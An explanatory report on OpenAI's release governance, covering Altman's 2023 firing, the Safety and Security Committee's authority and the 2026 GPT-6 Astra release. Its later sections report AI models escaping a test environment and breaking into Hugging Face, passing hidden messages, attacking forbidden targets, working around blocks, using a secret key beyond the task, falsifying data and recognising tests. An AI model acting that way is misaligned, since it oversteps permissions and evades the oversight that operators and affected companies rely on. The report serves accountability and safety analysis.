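Murati gave the most direct evidence about where this claim came from. In a video deposition, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the DSB, and that this was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Sutskever had made the same allegation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors shortly before they fired Altman, so it appeared to be the word of two senior executives against his.

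In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about the memo. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that his support added very little to the claim. All his screenshots about the matter came from Murati, and he had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said of the last point, adding that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

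Murati knew first-hand what Altman had told her about the legal department. It is less certain whether the DSB reviewed the model, since Toner said it had not and Sutskever could not confirm it. At the trial, Musk's lawyer listed four former directors and executives who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to another Piedmont Exedra report.

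Musk's lawyers also asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, what a nonprofit board should do if a chief executive skipped a safety review and falsely said that none was needed. He said the board could not accept this conduct even if the model proved safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his answer assumed the facts he was given. But his reasoning applies to any review before release. A review is meant to find out whether a model is safe, so a good outcome doesn't show that skipping it was justified.

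### The removal and return of Sam Altman

By October 2023 the directors were already discussing whether to fire Altman. That month Toner co-published a paper that mentioned criticism of how easily users could get around OpenAI's safeguards and described Anthropic more favorably. Altman objected, partly because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Sutskever also thought publishing such a paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing Toner. Toner complained that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her out, and witnesses at the trial described him misrepresenting McCauley's views on the matter.

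In the same weeks, two executives told the independent directors (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive) about their experiences with Altman. According to Toner, they described "psychological abuse" and said he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI. The directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a memo by disappearing email, and began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He did not send it to the full board because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

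Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year but hadn't considered it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Departures in 2023 left six directors, including Altman and Brockman, so the other four had a majority. They voted to remove Altman on November 16 and told him by video call the next day. They also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive.

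The public announcement gave one reason, that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The Verge (2026) notes that this was vague and prompted many conspiracy theories. According to Fortune (2023), a message to staff that weekend ruled out several explanations, including safety, and blamed a "breakdown in communications". Employees heard little else from the directors, and many feared for the company.

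Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the board to resign, and OpenAI later said that over 95% had signed by the end. Microsoft, which would eventually invest $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

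Not everyone who wanted Altman back thought well of him. Murati, who had contributed to the case against him, testified that she had been worried about the company "completely blowing up". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, also thought his return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart. Toner added that many employees supported his return because they were about to make a lot of money by selling shares, and that some did so because they were afraid he would punish critics if he came back. The financial motive is easy to believe, but the fear is harder to check because frightened employees would have had good reason to sign the letter and say nothing.

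Hagey had reported that Sutskever expected the staff to cheer, but he said under oath that he had thought they would not feel strongly either way. Both expectations were badly wrong. He also testified that over the same weekend the board briefly discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and letting Anthropic's leaders run it. The other directors were much more open to the idea than he was, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

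Altman returned as chief executive the following Tuesday. He testified that he had been angry and hurt, but was willing to "run back into the burning building" if the company met his conditions. One was replacing the old board with a stable new one that "would work with me". Toner and McCauley left the board, as did Sutskever, who had already changed sides. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left.

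### Was the firing about releases?

Taylor and Summers oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In a statement that Transformer reproduced, Taylor said the investigation had found that the old board had not fired Altman over concerns about product safety, how fast the company was moving, its finances, or what it had told investors and customers. OpenAI's March 2024 summary added that trust had broken down, that the board had the right to fire Altman, and that his conduct had not required it to. OpenAI did not publish the report itself, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers treated the disputed safety reviews.

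Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the firing was about trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. At trial, she cited a lack of "honesty and candor" and "resistance to board oversight". No director has said that the board fired Altman because a particular model was too dangerous to release.

But releases were part of the reason the directors didn't trust Altman. The incidents involving ChatGPT, the Indian test, the three enhancements and GPT-4 Turbo all concerned what the board knew about a model's release or review. WilmerHale's conclusion is consistent with this, because a director can object to a false statement about a safety review without believing that the model is unsafe. But it would be misleading to cite the conclusion as evidence that the dispute had nothing to do with how OpenAI checked its models.

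The directors also had serious complaints that were unrelated to releases. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund while presenting himself as having no financial interest in the company. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. The directors also believed he had lied to get rid of Toner. Executives accused him of setting colleagues against each other, and Zilis was uneasy about a proposed energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Both men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal. We can't know whether the board would have fired Altman over the releases alone, but the executives' accounts seem to have led it to act on a long-running worry.

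At the trial, Altman himself blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found him "highly forthcoming" during six months of almost daily contact. But this was after the crisis had given him strong reason to keep directors informed, so their experience is weak evidence of how forthcoming he was in 2022.

### Why the power to fire him gave the board little control over launches

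The directors usually learned of releases too late to delay them. They heard about ChatGPT after it was online and about Microsoft's test in India after it had begun. Most of their information came through Altman, and the executives who doubted him did not tell the independent directors so until October 2023. Directors had no obvious way, other than asking management, to find out whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved a feature.

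Even with better information, the board would have had no agreed point at which to reject a release. The DSB belonged to OpenAI and Microsoft as companies, and its approval did not count as approval by OpenAI's board. OpenAI could launch a product unless the directors called a meeting, won a majority and instructed Altman not to proceed. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo also showed that if a company reviews only new models, someone has to decide whether a faster version of an old one counts as new. Altman allegedly answered that question by citing a legal opinion that nobody had given.

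The board had authority over the company, so it could have required a vote before each major release or had the DSB send its decisions straight to a director. Toner said the directors had been working on better structures and processes for some time. But until mid-2023 Altman's critics probably lacked the votes to impose a rule he opposed. Any such rule would also have depended on somebody reporting each launch in time.

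The board's strong remedy was to dismiss Altman, which was badly suited to a dispute over a release. Dismissing him wouldn't have withdrawn GPT-4 Turbo or sent it back for review. It would have put Murati in charge of the next launch, which might have improved matters, but at the risk of losing most of the staff. If those employees had all moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have kept its legal powers over a nearly empty company, with no say over the similar models they built there. For a director worried about unsafe releases, that could easily be worse than keeping Altman.

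The need for secrecy made it even harder to fire Altman. Toner said the directors told almost no one except their lawyers, because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. Secrecy kept them from preparing Microsoft or the staff, and it also limited their evidence. Sutskever never checked Murati's claims with the other people involved, and he recalled no discussion with the directors about doing so. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. More experienced directors might have hired investigators first, but Altman would have heard about the inquiry sooner if more people had been questioned.

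A chief executive may still behave better because a board can fire him, even if it never does. That threat was weak while most directors were friendly to Altman. It can't have become much stronger after the board fired him in November 2023 and everyone saw how his staff and largest investor reacted. The directors might have used a power to delay one launch by two weeks, because that would have been a much less drastic step than firing him.

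### GPT-4o's week of testing

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had a new board and the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a written procedure that let the board reverse management's decisions. GPT-4o was the first big chance to use the framework. Staff squeezed the tests into one week to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set, according to a *Washington Post* investigation republished by the Sun Journal.

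Three people familiar with the testing of GPT-4o said anonymously that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they mainly complained that the company treated the new procedure as an afterthought. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

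OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" on GPT-4o but recognized that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, though the schedule was "squeezed". Staff had rehearsed for weeks and had human testers ready in several cities. OpenAI also told the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers had worked with versions of the model for several months. That was real scrutiny, but most of it must have been of earlier versions, and the preparedness tests had to be run on the version OpenAI meant to launch.

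In April the preparedness team had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The agreement shows how firmly the launch date was fixed. It was also a sensible precaution, since a worrying result would not have forced anyone to choose between the model and the date.

The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results. The *Post* did not report whether the directors played any part, or whether anyone had told them about the schedule. The preparedness team member recalled colleagues saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." Held said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. About two weeks after the launch, the board set up the Safety and Security Committee.

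## What power does OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee have over a release?

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. OpenAI promised this to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, and the committee's chair later testified that the committee had formally asked for two delays. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, which is older than that promise, the chief executive makes the decisions and the committee can only review them. OpenAI has not published the contract that should settle how the promise and the framework apply together.

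### How the committee gained its powers

OpenAI's board created the committee on May 28, 2024, to make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had four directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman (a former general counsel of Sony) and Sam Altman. It also had five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. Altman and several people who worked for him were therefore advising the board about his own launches.

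OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced on September 16 that, as a result of the 90-day review, the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it, and Altman left the committee. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases and report to it on how models behaved after launch.

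The committee would also have the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed any safety concerns. That phrase left it unclear whether the committee could order a delay by itself or needed the other directors. In a February update for an AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) attributed the authority to the committee without mentioning the full board.

OpenAI's plans to restructure put all this in doubt. The company first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from Delaware and California, it settled on a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would control. The SSC could have moved to the PBC's own board, but both states insisted that it stay with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation.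 The foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

In the most recent change, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026, and the Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three, though he described these numbers as subjective beliefs. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Among the steps developers could take, he listed slowing development, which he argued may be necessary.

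| Date | Change | Directors on the committee afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2024 | The board creates the committee. | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Seligman |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led US Cyber Command, joins. | Taylor (chair), Altman, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |
| September 16, 2024 | OpenAI announces the independent committee, without Altman or Taylor. | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |
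| September 9, 2026 | Christiano announces that he is joining. | Kolter (chair), Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman |

The last row assumes that no 2024 member has since left the committee. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were still directors of the Foundation in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who criticized the restructuring.

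### Who decides, according to each document

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate makes the launch decision. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises on the decision but cannot block it. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports, and the full board can reverse it.

OpenAI's leaders can replace the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) every year, and the chair they choose makes the group's final decisions. But OpenAI must record the SAG's decision and its reasons, so a director who asks can find out whether the chief executive followed the group's advice. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, except for very sensitive information.

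The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed six months after the framework came out, gives the committee a much stronger role.

| | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | California memorandum, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC's role | It reviews decisions and can demand reports. | It has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security (paragraph 9). |
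| Who can stop a release | The full board can, by reversing the decision. | The SSC can, by requiring safeguards or a halt (paragraph 11). |
| A model that meets the release criteria | The board may still reverse the decision "where necessary". | The SSC may halt the release anyway (paragraph 11). |
| What directors may consider | The framework has no rule on this. | The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security (paragraph 8). |
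| How the text can change | The SAG recommends changes and the chief executive decides. | Both parties must agree in writing to end the memorandum (paragraph 27). |

In the hypothetical Heron case, a flaw is found in the model's biology safeguards on the Friday before a Tuesday launch, and the chief executive decides to go ahead. Under the framework, the SSC could demand a report over the weekend, but only the full board could reverse him. OpenAI wrote that text when it had one board. It now has two, and the Foundation's board presumably still holds the power. With Christiano, that board has eleven members, so a majority of the full board would be six. The SSC's five members would need at least one more vote, and Altman holds one of the others.

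Under the memorandum, the committee itself could make OpenAI fix the flaw before release, even if the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had found the safeguards good enough. If the committee decides by simple majority, that would take three members.

The practical meaning of an "effective approval right" is less clear. It might mean that OpenAI cannot release a model until the committee agrees, but "effective" could also cover a looser arrangement in which management is expected to resolve the committee's objections. Paragraph 9 describes the right as consistent with practice before the restructuring, and O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported Kolter's view that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. One of these, Kolter said, was the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". A right to request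 a delay is weaker than a right of approval unless management has to comply.

Both documents could be accurate if the chief executive decides first and the launch then waits for the committee's approval. OpenAI could have explained this in its Frontier Governance Framework, published seven months after the memorandum. Instead, that document refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. The appendix is the April 2025 text, which contains no approval right. Not For Private Gain calls the Preparedness Framework outdated partly for this reason. The rewrite that OpenAI promised in August 2026 could correct the omission.

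It is also unclear how much control the committee has over the release rules. In 2024 OpenAI planned a single safety and security framework, with clear criteria for launches, that the SSC would approve. Changes to the *Preparedness Framework* go through the SAG and the chief executive. OpenAI will present material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the SSC "for oversight", which could mean that the committee must approve them or only that it is told about them. If the committee can halt releases but cannot set the release criteria, it has to raise the same objection to one model after another.

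### A duty to consider only the mission

Paragraph 8 of the memorandum says that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, must require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This rule is stricter than the usual one for a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance different interests. It also covers decisions by members of the Safety and Security Committee.

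In Heron's case, the duty would bar a director from defending the Tuesday launch on the grounds that OpenAI would lose sales to the competitor that launches on Thursday. But the director could argue that launching on Tuesday serves the mission, because revenue pays for safety research or because a less careful company might otherwise take the lead. OpenAI's directors might sincerely believe this, and a court would find it hard to tell whether a director who argued it was really thinking about money.

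The duty also applies to directors, but the framework gives the launch decision to the chief executive or a delegate. Altman is both chief executive and a director. A delegate might not be a director, and paragraph 8 does not mention executives who are not on the board.

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's directors often did not know what the company was about to release. Paragraph 10 addresses this problem. The SSC's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's, but he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive everything the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety and security. This is an improvement, but if management has not told the company's board about Heron's flaw, paragraph 10 does not entitle Kolter to hear of it. He could demand a report under the framework, but he would first have to suspect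 that something was wrong.

Paragraph 14 required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one more "current" director of the nonprofit serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment, about seven weeks before the deadline, appears to have been OpenAI's attempt to meet this requirement. It satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice's version, which requires two Foundation directors who are not on the company's board. It satisfies California's version if "current" means anyone serving when the year is up, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. The first reading seems more sensible because the paragraph's purpose is to have a second director without a seat on the company's board.

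### Who could enforce the promises

The *Preparedness Framework* is a company policy that OpenAI can change without asking anyone outside the company. California law does require OpenAI to follow its Frontier Governance Framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Not For Private Gain. It is unclear whether that requirement covers the appendix OpenAI cites in that framework.

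The memorandum is an agreement between California's attorney general and the nonprofit. If the nonprofit broke it, the attorney general could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no expiry date, but it lists no penalties and gives employees, customers and the public no role in enforcing it. The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring partly because he relied on these promises, and he reserved all his other rights.

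The company did not sign as a separate party. Its directors have to follow its certificate of incorporation, and the company has to follow its contract with the Foundation, which gives the SSC its approval right. The Foundation could presumably sue under that contract if the company launched Heron against the committee's wishes. It could also dismiss the company's directors, which would probably be quicker. Either step would be awkward for the Foundation's board, because nine of its eleven members also sit on the company's board.

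In Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice considers OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity". Delaware also required similar promises as a condition of not objecting to the restructuring, so its attorney general could act if California's did not.

Neither attorney general is well placed to stop a particular launch. The California memorandum provides for quarterly meetings with senior people from the company and twice-yearly meetings with the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee, but requires none with the SSC. An attorney general would probably learn of a dispute over Heron after the launch, unless somebody reported it sooner.

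The officials are better able to protect the committee's powers over the long run. The Foundation must give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Notice is weaker than a veto, but OpenAI also promised that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so the attorney general could argue in court that taking that power away would break the agreement.

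### How the committee has used its power

The committee's first known review was of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The committee examined the criteria OpenAI had used to judge o1 fit for launch and the results of o1's safety tests. OpenAI did not disclose when the review took place or what the committee concluded. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and the board's written consent setting out the committee's authority is dated September 15, so the committee probably had only its original advisory role at the time of the preview.

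For a long time after that, the public could not tell whether the committee had ever held anything back. When O'Brien asked in November 2025, Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential. He answered on May 12, 2026, while testifying in *Musk v. Altman*. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which ended up delaying the model. He testified that the committee had met no pushback.

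There is no good reason to doubt that the delays happened. Kolter testified about them under oath, OpenAI's executives would also remember them, and his claim was modest. He did have some reason to present the committee as active, because Musk was accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. (The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.)

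It is unclear how much the delays mattered, because the quoted testimony does not specify which models were delayed, for how long or why. Two month-long delays while engineers rebuilt a filter, with a competitor about to launch, would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power than two one-day delays while somebody finished a report. The absence of pushback fits either case, since management might have accepted the committee's authority or might not have minded a short wait. Nobody outside OpenAI knows of a case in which the committee refused a release that the chief executive was determined to make.

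The informal delays may be the better evidence of the committee's power. If the committee delays a model by asking for more data before a "final review", at least some launches must wait for it to finish. That looks more like a power of approval than anything in the *Preparedness Framework*, and it is far more power than the board had in 2022.

The committee's role in decisions before release is less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. The company said the SSC would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier warning signs, which went back to May. The SSC's remit covers developing models as well as deploying them, so it had grounds to ask about those tests, but it could ask about specific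 incidents only if it knew of them.

Employees could tell the committee about such things directly. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC and the SAG as the bodies responsible for overseeing safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked with outside organizations only as their jobs allowed. This is their side of a disputed dismissal, but if they are right about the fear, the committee will hear less from the people who run the tests and depend more on management. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, outside researchers began assessing models and safeguards from inside the company. Their findings could make up for some of this if those findings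 reach the committee.

### What OpenAI has not published

The board's written consent of September 15, 2024 defines the SSC's authority. The California Attorney General's memorandum quotes one passage, which gives the committee the job of "overseeing and reviewing" how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and deploys models. That passage alone would support little more than a right to review. The power to halt a release may come from another part of the consent, or from practice that developed around it.

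The contract that grants the approval right is also unpublished. California's attorney general must receive a copy, along with any material amendments. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has revealed nothing about the contract, including whether it remains in place. The contract should show whether a launch has to wait for a vote, and what happens if the committee doesn't respond in time. It might also show whether a faster or cheaper version of an approved model needs fresh approval, the point in dispute over GPT-4 Turbo.

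OpenAI also hasn't explained what it counts as "safety and security". Those words set the limits of both the approval right and the duty to consider only the mission. Kolter interpreted them broadly when he spoke to O'Brien, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, theft of model weights, agents that leak data, and the effect of chatbots on people's mental health. On that view, the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users fell within the committee's remit, even though it fell outside the *Preparedness Framework*. The contract might define the words much more narrowly. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. This case is harder because such an agreement could affect how people use a model in dangerous settings without being a release.

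OpenAI has some reason to keep the committee's discussions private. Describing a flaw could help attackers until engineers fix it, and directors may speak more frankly in private. These reasons don't apply to the contract, and they apply only weakly to a list of past delays with their lengths and general causes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who later co-wrote Not For Private Gain's review, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" or just words on paper, and that nobody knew which yet. Kolter's testimony has since provided some evidence for the first. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, but outsiders can currently verify very little about his committee.

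### The annual report and a stock market listing

OpenAI also promised California that it would publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None had appeared by early September 2026, when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance. The restructuring had closed in late October 2025, so the group expected the first report soon. It asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when and how the SSC had delayed releases, how the company had told the committee about security incidents, and what staff and money the committee had. The memorandum does not require any of this, so OpenAI could fulfill its promise with a report that never mentions the committee.

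OpenAI may also sell shares to the public. Its finance chief told employees in August 2026 that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the committee's rights. The Foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. As long as the Foundation keeps those shares, the company needs its written approval to change the mission and, with some exceptions, to create other shares that can vote for directors. Buying ordinary shares on a stock exchange would not by itself give investors control of the board.

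The Foundation could agree to change these terms to make a listing more attractive to investors. It would have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. The 21-day requirement does not cover changes to the contract behind the SSC's approval right. A material change to the committee's authority also requires advance notice, but the memorandum sets no minimum period. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the contract would survive a listing.

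Even with the same legal rights, the committee would be under more pressure after a stock market listing. News that it had held back a major model could lower the share price within minutes, and investors might sue over what the company had told them about the launch. The company's directors would still have to ignore shareholders' financial interests when dealing with the safety problem itself. But a listing might make the committee's powers easier to check, because American companies generally have to file their certificate of incorporation and important contracts with securities regulators before they sell shares to the public. Those filings could include the agreement between the company and the Foundation.

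## What happened when OpenAI's Astra reached the highest risk level?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. No OpenAI model had reached that level before. The company had promised to halt development of any such model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. It slowed down but does not appear to have stopped all work on Astra. It had also said it expected to update the framework before releasing such a model, but it released Astra without doing so. Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends largely on what "halt" and "specified" mean.

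### The break-in at Hugging Face

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models taking a test of hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. They also got into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and accounts on four other services. According to Not For Private Gain, around 700 AI agents took part in the attack.

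OpenAI's release procedure could not have prevented this attack, because no model was being released. The attack came out of the kind of testing that release decisions depend on. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and its monitors of the models' reasoning did not cover these tests. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to offer to customers.

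One rule in the *Preparedness Framework* might have applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack and which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The rule requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before its staff use such a model on a large scale. But the framework does not make clear whether testing hundreds of copies counts as large-scale use.

OpenAI had also missed warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs in late May that the models were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realize how much these signs mattered, and tests resumed once staff had fixed the immediate faults. Not For Private Gain adds that responders had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised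 that stopping them "was not required". Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If a model can do serious harm during testing, those decisions may matter as much as the decision to launch.

### Four weeks in August

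Astra took no part in the attack. But on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

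On August 18, OpenAI revealed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller runs continued. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

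The dates of the two-week pause don't fit the halt that the framework requires for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure the training systems. If the two weeks were over by August 18, the pause must have begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. In response to Astra's own results, OpenAI stopped only the work that broke the new security rules.

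One of the August changes gave staff more power to stop a run. If OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of an important security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. So a run should now stop when the evidence is unclear, whereas in June the tests continued.

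OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 because new safety and security requirements were in place. Two days earlier, it had told the public that the run remained on hold. OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on September 1, after the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks on them. OpenAI had never announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long the safety work delayed its release.

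### The evidence for release

OpenAI had two dangers to address. Attackers might use Astra, or Astra might do something harmful that no user had asked for.

For the first danger, OpenAI's main published figure was Astra's refusal rate on trick requests for help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5%, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* explains that OpenAI built its fixed sets of trick requests to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognize familiar tricks, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

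At a failure rate of 8.5%, a persistent attacker could still succeed. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and some attackers choose theirs far better than others. OpenAI's filters and investigators could also stop some attempts that get past the model.

The evidence on the second danger came from tests of whether Astra stayed within its permitted scope. In the test most similar to the July incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier target nearby that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55% of the time. Astra never did, although it solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI designed this test after the incident and did not build training exercises to match it.

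The other results were also better for Astra, though not perfect:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A second model blocks an action as unsafe, and the model tries to get around the block. | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a warning, such as a message denying access, and looks for another way through. | 64% | 19% |
| The model follows improper instructions that it finds on a message board. | 52% | 0% |
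| OpenAI's monitor flags a serious unapproved action in a replay of 54,218 tasks from its own staff. | 73 flags | 34 flags |

The replay is probably the best guide to ordinary use because the tasks were real. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in every 1,600 tasks, so someone who runs thousands of tasks a day would expect to see flagged behavior regularly. In one case, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, when the user had only asked it why notifications were arriving twice.

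Limited access was the third part of OpenAI's case. The general release could help with defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue program. Limiting access relies less on Astra's own judgment, but OpenAI warned that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

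### Weaknesses OpenAI disclosed

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, got worse results than OpenAI when it tested whether Astra would attack only its assigned targets. It put Astra in simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. OpenAI's planted-target test produced no such attacks, but it covered only two targets. The effect of clear instructions is somewhat reassuring, but people often forget to write them.

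Astra often identified these challenges as possible simulations, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in them. It may have attacked only because it treated the challenges as simulated. The institute could not tell how much this explained the attacks, and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card.

The same problem affects the favorable results. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one exercise, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could think. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way.

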